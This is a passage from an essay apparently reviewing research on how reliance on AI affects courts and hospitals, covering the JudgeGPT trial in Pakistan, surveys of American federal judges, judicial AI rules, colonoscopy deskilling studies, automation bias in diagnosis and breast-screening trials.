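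Organisations that do the same tasks can differ as well. *Advancing a Systemic Perspective on Multidisciplinary Teams* compares four multiple sclerosis hospitals that looked identical on their organisation charts. In practice, one grouped its staff by profession, and the other three organised them, to varying degrees, around the patient's course of care. Patients had a continuous relationship with the people treating them in only one of the four. A nurse there might notice that a summary had left something out because she would already know the patient, whereas staff meeting the patient for the first time would have to rely on the summary.

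This is a reason to be careful about borrowing safeguards, even from an organisation of the same kind. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) notes that bureaucracies sometimes imitate similar organisations without considering whether the arrangement suits them. A benefits office that copied a hospital's practice of reviewing every reported error would miss most of its own errors, because few claimants report them.

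Money and staffing may matter more than any of the six answers, because a benefits officer with too many claims has no time to read the original documents. A little evidence suggests that staffing matters more in some kinds of agency than in others. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (Resh and Cho, 2019) coded more than 20,000 stated objectives of American federal agencies by whether success depended on the agency's own work. Unfilled posts for presidential appointees were associated with worse performance only in agencies that matched none of Wilson's types. But those are senior posts, and a shortage of caseworkers could have quite different effects.

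Researchers could test this more directly by removing the same share of relevant facts from summaries in well-staffed and badly staffed benefits offices and courts, using practice files so that nobody is harmed. If the results differed more between the two benefits offices than between the well-staffed office and the well-staffed court, a government worried about AI would do better to hire more caseworkers than to write separate rules for each institution.

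## What do courts risk when judges use AI?

A judge fails a seller if he overlooks an email in her case because his AI summary left it out, even if she would have lost anyway. He also fails a tenant if he signs an eviction order without looking at her defence, however strong the landlord's case is.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives a tenant in a dispute with her landlord the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal. She knows the judge's name, so she can object if he is related to the landlord. No minister can tell him how to decide. He has to hear both sides and give reasons, which help her decide whether an appeal is worth the money and let a higher court check his reasoning.

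A judge who relies on AI can fail a litigant without making any legal mistake. If he picks a winner on a hunch and has a chatbot write the reasons, they may be legally excellent, but an appeal court would be checking an argument that played no part in his decision. Judges could do something similar long before AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, mentions a study of American trademark disputes in which courts claimed to weigh up to thirteen factors but seem to have used only two. AI makes such reasons much easier to produce.

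Some cases also have no agreed answer to check a ruling against. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) summarises an argument that computation can't replace judgement where the law rests on values that people still dispute. Lawmakers may never have foreseen the kind of facts involved, or a legal standard may fit both sides' accounts equally well. Sometimes a judge has to weigh values that can't be measured on the same scale. A language model can write a fluent answer in any of these cases, but someone still has to choose that answer and take responsibility for it.

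### How much American federal judges use AI

It is hard to count how often judges privately delegate work to AI, so most of what we know comes from their own accounts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey in December 2025 to 502 federal judges chosen at random from 1,738. Only 112 answered. Even if those judges were typical, the figures could be off by about nine percentage points either way, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

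More than 60% of the judges surveyed had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%). Five judges (4.5%) said they used AI to inform decisions, and two (1.8%) said they used it to make them. The questionnaire didn't define either phrase, so those two judges could have meant anything from a scheduling order to a final ruling.

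The survey gives two figures for judges who don't use AI. Asked how often they used each of twelve products, 38.4% answered "never" to all twelve. A later question asked what they used AI for, and 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work." The gap comes from fifteen judges who ticked that box after reporting that they used one of the products, seven of them rarely, five monthly and three weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot, or used AI too seldom to think it counted. Some may regard a search in Westlaw, a legal database with AI features, as ordinary research. A court that wants to know how much its judges use AI should probably ask about products by name.

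Judges know less about their staff's use of AI, and some said they weren't sure whether their clerks used it. A third of judges allowed it in their chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without banning it, and 24.1% had no official policy. When asked about training, 45.5% said court administrators had offered them none, and another 15.7% didn't know whether any had been offered. About three quarters of the judges who had been offered training attended.

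Several judges worried that they would lose skills or that the next generation would never develop them. One, whose spouse teaches and sees what AI does to students' writing, wrote that "the undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030." Another thought that judges and clerks need to do research and analysis regularly to keep thinking critically. These fears of deskilling and never-skilling are informed, but the survey didn't test anyone's skills.

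### Two orders with AI errors

In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion containing errors that he later blamed on an intern's use of generative AI. Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him to explain. Neals replied in October that the intern's law school prohibited such use, and he banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

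Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, had to replace a July 2025 order that blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. Wingate told Senator Chuck Grassley that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the draft had gone out before its usual review.

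Lawyers in the two cases spotted the errors and told the judges. But this check works best on things a lawyer can look up, such as a quotation, and she can't look up whether the judge thought about her argument. In Esquel, neither side noticed the chatbot's stray line. Courts can also rely on precedents invented by AI, even though lawyers can look those up. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes an Indian case that reached the Supreme Court after a trial court did so.

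Neals's ban has an obvious weakness, because the intern's law school already had a ban and the intern used AI anyway. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who trains other judges to use AI, told Bloomberg Government that new interns learned to write with these tools and may arrive thinking it's fine to use them. She prefers written guidelines, and uses AI herself for some first drafts of orders.

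### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran an experiment to test whether AI makes courts work better, which surveys and scandals can't show. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts and randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups.

JudgeGPT combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search engine covering 128,292 court rulings and 943 statutes. For each question, it retrieved the ten passages that best matched and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open. The targeted course taught judges which tasks suited the tool and how to check its answers against the sources, in six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. The generic course covered technology and law, but not JudgeGPT.

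| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Targeted | 56 | 212 |
| Access and generic training | 180 | Yes | Generic | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Generic | – | – |

The last two columns show how much more judges used the tool than the control group did. Judges who took the targeted course used it far more. They asked it more often to improve or summarise a text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where a language model is more likely to invent things and its answers take judges longer to check.

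The trial's best-known result is a 6.3% rise in the number of cases resolved, but this figure doesn't come from comparing the three groups. Pakistan publishes its case numbers by district and not by judge. The available records also stopped at the end of 2024, before the control group had even begun its course. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared 118 districts according to the share of their judges who had joined the first targeted course, in March 2024. They estimated that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if that share went from zero to 100%. In the median district it was about 20%, which gives

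0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases,

or 6.3% of the 29,201 cases that an average district resolves in a year.

This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the randomised groups would have been. Judges volunteered for the trial, so a district's share depended partly on how many of its judges were keen. Districts with high and low shares did look similar beforehand, and their case numbers had not been diverging, but there is only one year of results. The size of the effect is also surprising. If the trained judges produced the whole gain, each must have resolved about 32% more cases (9,239 ÷ 29,201), with a tool that judges on the targeted course opened about three times a fortnight. They didn't report working longer hours. The district figures include nobody who had the tool without the targeted course, so they show at most that the tool and the course together raised output.

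Judges who hurry might decide badly, so the researchers looked for a drop in quality. Appeals, normally about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, fell by less than 1% in the median district, too little to distinguish confidently from no change. The researchers also had a newer OpenAI model compare rulings each judge had written before and after their courses. The model rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, against 42% for the control group, although the difference could be due to chance under a stricter statistical test. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Rulings did not become longer or harder to read, and the researchers found no change in biased language about women or religion.

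The chat logs are less comforting, although nearly 60% of prompts only asked for information and about a fifth gave JudgeGPT a task whose outcome the judge had apparently settled. In the remaining fifth, judges delegated something close to judging by asking the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input. That seems like far more delegation than American judges admit to, though the Pakistani figure is a share of prompts and the American one is a share of people. The targeted course seems to have moved judges towards deciding first and then asking for help with the text.

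We don't yet know whether the extra rulings were correct. Higher courts in Pakistan can take years to hear an appeal, so the researchers couldn't count reversals. About 98% of resolved cases drew no appeal of the kind they counted. They also didn't test what judges could do without the tool. If a year with JudgeGPT had made judges worse at reasoning on their own, the researchers could still have found the same number of resolved cases, the same number of appeals and the same quality in AI-assisted rulings. They could still test for this by giving judges from all three groups the same practice case file to decide without AI, then asking lawyers to mark the rulings without knowing who wrote them.

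### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Criminal courts have used a simpler technology, the risk score, for much longer. It uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The judge sees the score before deciding on bail or a sentence, and can ignore it. Most of these scores come from old statistical formulas, although people often call them AI.

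Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a score that predicts well may still predict no better than judges, and that one that predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions. The scores predict moderately well. In studies of six bail tools, a randomly chosen defendant who went on to do what the score is meant to predict had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%.

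Studies comparing algorithms with judges have had mixed results. In one American study, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, apparently because they gave too much weight to the current charge. In the study's simulation, following an algorithm instead could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But another study found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, made more mistakes than judges and was needlessly harsh.

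Giving judges risk scores seems to change little. In the first randomised trial in a working court, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation 70% of the time, yet they made about as many mistakes as judges who hadn't seen it. A combined analysis of 22 other studies found small falls in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had serious flaws. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects so far are modest at most and see no sign of overreliance. In Virginia, such recommendations influenced judges less over time.

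This is some evidence against automation bias in judges, but it may not carry over to chatbots. A score gives the judge one number to set beside her own view of the defendant, while an AI draft gives her a complete view with reasons attached. Rejecting a draft also takes more work than disagreeing with a score, because she has to write a new one.

### Why have a human judge at all?

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, is happy for judges to use AI to find their way through the documents in a large fraud case, but thinks it should never replace judges. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that impression and emotional response are part of judging, and that AI cannot empathise with people. He also predicts that people will be less willing to accept an adverse decision from a machine.

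There is evidence that judges do respond to people in this way, though that doesn't show that they should. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent, and prompting didn't make it behave more like a human judge. These results suggest that an unsympathetic defendant with a strong legal case might fare better with GPT-4o, though newer models might behave differently.

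Human sympathy also favours some people over others. When judges in Virginia departed from the recommended sentence, defendants who were married or had a job tended to get leniency, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. According to Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Zoe McCallum makes a similar point in her case for AI judges. She argues that an AI knows the law thoroughly, doesn't get worse as the day goes on, and is less biased than people. Downes replies that people sense countless small things about why others act as they do, even when they can't put them into words. That may be true, but if a judge can't say what moved her, she can't put it in her reasons, so the loser can't appeal against it.

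Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions were made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who had consulted an algorithm and kept the final say. As Sumption would expect, participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the person. But adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. It closed completely among white and conservative participants and only partly among Black liberals.

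Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human review makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Participants were judging decisions about other people, and a defendant facing prison may care more about how closely the judge examined the case. Still, public confidence is a poor measure of whether judges think for themselves, because a court could keep that confidence long after its judges had stopped.

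The tenant in the eviction case also has a right to a hearing within a reasonable time, and AI has most to offer in reducing delays. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and it had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. Judges in the JudgeGPT trial decided an average of 115 cases a month, more than five every working day, which leaves little time for long reflection that AI could displace. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on the tool saves about $38.50, mostly because the courts would otherwise need more judges to do the same work.

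Better-funded courts have delays too. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey of American judges, wrote a 130-page ruling in the traditional way and then had AI draft the findings of fact from the public documents. He told Bloomberg Government that with AI the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. His estimate comes from one case, but eight months is a long time for people waiting on a result.

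Sumption suspects that the gains will disappoint ministers, and he may be right, for a reason judges raised in the federal survey. People without lawyers now use AI to produce long, polished and often hopeless filings, and judges have to read them all. Some of these people have good claims that they couldn't have made before, which improves access to justice even if other cases wait longer. The argument for using AI to reduce delay seems strong in Pakistan, where the alternative to a judge with AI may be years without any judge. It is much weaker in courts where judges have time to read the papers, and those judges also have more skill to lose.

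### What courts' own rules require

The administrative office of the US federal courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but declined to share the text with Bloomberg Government. The office told Grassley that judges are accountable for all the work they do with AI, and Neals wrote that the guidance allows judges to use and experiment with AI tools. A litigant who can't read the guidance can't easily complain that a judge broke it.

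The October 2025 version of the public guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising but advises against using it for legal research. American judges use AI most for legal research, but they mainly use specialist legal tools, while the English advice is chiefly about general chatbots. The guidance doesn't generally require judges to disclose how they prepared a ruling, so McNall, the tax judge who told the parties about his Copilot summaries, went further than he had to. Australia has no national rule, and each court or tribunal makes its own, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *President's speech Australian perspective AI and judging*.

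India has proposed much stricter rules. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) went out for public comment in June. The rules would let AI assist a court but not decide cases, bail or whether a witness is credible, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained*. Courts would have to audit every tool at least once a year, and a committee could suspend any system used in a prohibited way, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide Cases, Says SC Draft Rules* (2026).

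According to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*, the draft also bars "black box" systems wherever they may affect personal liberty or legal rights. Read literally, this could rule out a tool like JudgeGPT for most work on judgments, because nobody can fully trace how a language model reaches its answer and almost every judgment affects someone's rights. If the final rules are looser, the ban's reach will depend largely on what counts as a black box.

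All these rules leave the decision with a human judge, as does the European Union's AI Act, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the judge really made it. The orders in Esquel, New Jersey and Mississippi came to light because someone had been careless. In Pakistan, the researchers could see that a fifth of prompts delegated something close to judging only because the judges had agreed to share their chat logs. A court could keep such logs for all its judges, but a government that obtained them could use them to pressure a judge it disliked. India's draft prohibits AI surveillance of judges, and Chubut's highest court treats a judge's deliberation as secret. A court could perhaps respect both concerns by keeping the logs on its own servers and publishing only anonymous totals, as the JudgeGPT researchers did. The totals would show how much judges delegate, though a defendant still couldn't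 find out whether his own judge had delegated.

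## What do hospitals risk when clinicians rely on AI?

A hospital with good records can count the cancers that its doctors missed and that surfaced later, whereas a court that published how often its judges delegate to AI would still not know whether their rulings were right. Medical mistakes injure people whether or not doctors use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. A hospital that turns down a good tool to protect its doctors' skills may therefore harm patients too.

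Many of those skills fade without practice. A doctor generally can't treat a competent adult without their consent, so someone also has to understand the options well enough to explain them.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards if their doctor has a high rate. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

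Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, according to *The Hospitalist*. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a relative fall of about a fifth.

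The random assignment makes it unlikely that doctors were saving the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, but it doesn't make the two periods comparable. The later patients may have been healthier in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, or detection may have been falling anyway. A group of centres that never got the tool would have helped settle this. The fall was larger at centres that started with high rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors are affected, but we would also expect it if some of those high rates had been partly luck.

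Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Someone who spends half the week using a tool that marks growths may look less carefully without it. That is no better for the patient, but a hospital could probably restore attention faster than skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a Norwegian trial. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did clearly worse in the last phase than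 in the first.

This doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Their estimate is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything from a rise of about two percentage points to a fall of about five, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

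A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Doctors probably do worse without AI while they are getting used to it, but there is no good evidence yet that the effect lasts.

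The harm from such a loss would depend on how often doctors work without the tool. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose AI adds 9 percentage points when it is on, but regular use lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. A hospital's overall detection rate would then rise if it used AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies (0.4 × 9 = 0.6 × 6). But if AI adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in Norway, any loss of skill would lower detection with no gain to offset it.

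The extra adenomas are also mostly small, and nobody has shown that finding them prevents deaths from cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may cause patients unnecessary procedures and worry.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

A more direct way to test whether doctors notice bad advice is to plant errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

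Doctors whose AI advice contained errors in half the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors given sound advice. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Every group in the trial took the course and received AI advice. The trial therefore shows that the course didn't fully protect doctors from the errors, but it can't show whether the course helped or whether an unreliable chatbot is worse than none.

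Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The size of these falls is a poor guide to ordinary screening, because the researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a tool in clinical use would, and no patient depended on the answers.

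A tool can also mislead doctors by failing to flag something. Ten British screening readers looked at mammograms on which the AI had missed a cancer. Their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that readers took an unmarked image as a sign that there was no cancer.

Doctors may still rely on an AI's wrong answers when they can see its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its citations and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

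The citations helped when the AI was right and made things worse when it was wrong. Among doctors who started with the right answer and then saw the AI give a wrong one, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but only eight of 23 did if they thought at least one supported it. The groups were small, and nobody randomised how convincing the citations were, so the questions with plausible citations may also have been harder. Still, doctors who read a source and find that it seems to support a wrong answer have already done more checking than most hospitals could ask for.

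Doctors accept bad advice from people as well as from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Doctors in a hospital without AI can still be misled by senior colleagues who are confident but wrong.

### Trials in which AI helped patients

The best evidence in AI's favour comes from breast screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI in the MASAI trial marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual two readers.

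In a screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. The AI could still have led them to miss more of the dangerous cancers, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that such cancers were not substantially more common with AI. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare.

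The trial is strong evidence that a hospital can use AI to find more cancers with less work. It didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone. It also didn't test whether the radiologists could still read scans as well without AI.

AI may have even more to offer where doctors are scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients. Half of the officers had GPT-4o check their notes during the consultation, at about four US cents per patient. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a child's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

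Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI. But AI did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the range of uncertainty extended from 45% lower to 8% higher.

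One reason may be that the officers often disregarded good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. In this trial, too little reliance seems to have been a bigger problem than too much. But the trial lasted less than three months, and officers may check the tool less as they come to trust it.

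### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

If doctors both follow bad advice and ignore good advice, an AI might do better without them. Three studies allow a comparison.

| Study | Doctors | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, described by Sánchez | 50 | Written cases, general medicine | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | The same kind of cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
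| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | Dermatology questions | 71% | 83% | about 88% |

The first row gives medians and the others give averages. The 88% figure is based on 192 of the dermatology questions, about 168 of which the AI answered correctly.

Goh and colleagues gave doctors ordinary access to GPT-4, and it made little difference. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who wrote their own first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% on their own, before seeing the AI's analysis, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look.

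Doctors who wrote their own analysis before seeing the AI's often didn't get an independent second opinion. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answer had apparently influenced the AI, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it looked.

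Written cases leave out much of what makes real patients difficult. For a study in *Science*, researchers gave an OpenAI model the actual records of emergency patients in Boston, with only the information the doctors had at the time. It diagnosed them more accurately than two experienced doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model worked from text alone and didn't have to examine anyone.

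Doctors may still know things that the AI leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American doctors cases based on real questions from general doctors to specialists. Doctors wrote better plans when they had AI, but still scored below leading models alone, partly because they left out some of the AI's good suggestions. If they had added everything the AI suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the AI's. So the doctors and the AI were making different mistakes, and combining their work better could help patients.

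Wu and colleagues also found that a doctor who followed only the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the tool. More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. But doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, and patients who wait months for a specialist may get no help in the meantime.

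### Doctors who train with AI

Never-skilling is a particular worry for residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training. Suppose a resident in an emergency department types each patient's symptoms into a chatbot before thinking of possible causes herself. Even if her diagnoses were excellent, she would get less practice at working out what could kill the patient in the next hour and at changing her mind as test results come in.

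This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* draws its warnings about trainees largely from opinion papers and surveys. Studies do find that beginners are more easily misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than other doctors do, and the inexperienced radiologists did much worse than the experienced ones. But beginners already know less, so these results don't show that AI stopped them from learning.

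The Norwegian trial comes closest to a test. Its less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and seem to have kept their skills afterwards, but they didn't clearly improve, despite gaining more than a year of experience. Each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had learned the basics without AI, unlike trainees who use it from the start.

Some of what AI teaches is also incomplete or wrong. According to Sánchez, experts reviewed GPT-4's descriptions of 184 diseases, written for teaching, and judged 56% good enough, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. Newer models would probably do better, but students are poorly equipped to notice the errors that remain.

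Medical schools could test whether AI prevents learning by giving trainees access to it at different times, chosen at random. Trainees who got access first might perform worse without AI but better with it, and schools would have to decide which result mattered more.

### When the tool stops working

If Swedish hospitals switched off their screening AI, two radiologists would again have to read every mammogram. The AI cut the reading by 44%, so a department that had reduced its staff to match would have about 1.8 times as much work as it was staffed for (1 ÷ 0.56). Its radiologists could fall behind even if they had lost none of their skill. A backlog of a few days is probably tolerable in screening, because the women have no symptoms.

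Other departments can't wait for an outage to end. Sánchez describes a trial in which AI found blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the stroke team, so that doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. During an outage, patients would lose those minutes even if every doctor could read the scan perfectly. They might lose more if staff had forgotten how they used to alert the team.

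Staff notice an outage, but they may not notice that an AI tool is often wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses see one patient at a time, so they could hardly have worked out either figure on the ward. To catch this kind of failure, a hospital needs skilled staff and also has to compare the tool's warnings with what happened to its patients.

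### Who is liable

A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI tool may be sued for the misdiagnosis, but she may also be sued for ignoring information she had if she rejects advice that turns out to be right. Courts usually judge malpractice by what other doctors customarily do, and there is no settled custom yet for using AI.

In September 2026 Sokol, a writer on medical ethics, reported that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. According to Sánchez, Sokol recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice with a reason other than that it came from an AI, and that they write that reason down.

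This seems sensible, and it would also help a hospital see where its doctors and its AI disagree. But it takes time, and the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted only 11 minutes. A patient's lawyer could also use records of ignored alerts, so a doctor may find it safer to follow the tool even when she thinks it is wrong. Doctors face similar pressure with NarxCare, because they risk their licences if they prescribe more opioids than it advises. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by also reviewing cases in which a doctor followed bad advice, so that the records aren't used mostly against doctors who trusted their own judgement.

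Suppliers generally expect the doctor to check the AI's output and take responsibility for it. But it is hard for a doctor to catch an omission, or a fault that shows up only across thousands of patients, as with the sepsis model. It would be fairer for the hospital and the supplier to take responsibility for errors that no individual doctor could have detected.

### Does the patient get more choice?

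Suppose a woman with early breast cancer can have either a mastectomy or a smaller operation followed by radiotherapy, with about the same chance of survival. An AI tool recommends the smaller operation. She lives three hours from the nearest radiotherapy unit and looks after her mother, so she might prefer the mastectomy. If her doctor presents the recommendation as the answer, she may never hear that she had a choice. A tool that listed every accepted treatment would avoid this.

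AI can also narrow a patient's options before she meets anyone. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm overlooked many Black patients. The researchers estimated that choosing patients by how ill they were would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nobody consulted the patients who missed out, and most could not have known that a programme had passed them over.

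Patients who consult a chatbot depend somewhat less on their doctor, but their own mistaken ideas can affect the answer. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on simulated patients, and all six diagnosed less accurately when the patient expressed biased views. A patient who says her chest pain is only stress may get a less accurate answer than one who just describes the pain.

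Most of the trials of AI measured diagnoses and treatment plans, so they provide little evidence about patients' choice. The Kenyan researchers did survey 826 patients, who were equally satisfied with and without AI. But GPT-4o was checking notes in the background, so patients had no particular reason to feel that they had more say.

Consent also depends on what doctors can tell people. A woman deciding whether to attend AI-assisted screening might want to know how many of the extra cancers it finds would never have caused harm, and MASAI's results can't show that. If a doctor relies on an AI recommendation she can't explain, the patient can accept or refuse it but can't weigh the reasons for it.

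### Should doctors keep skills that machines perform better?

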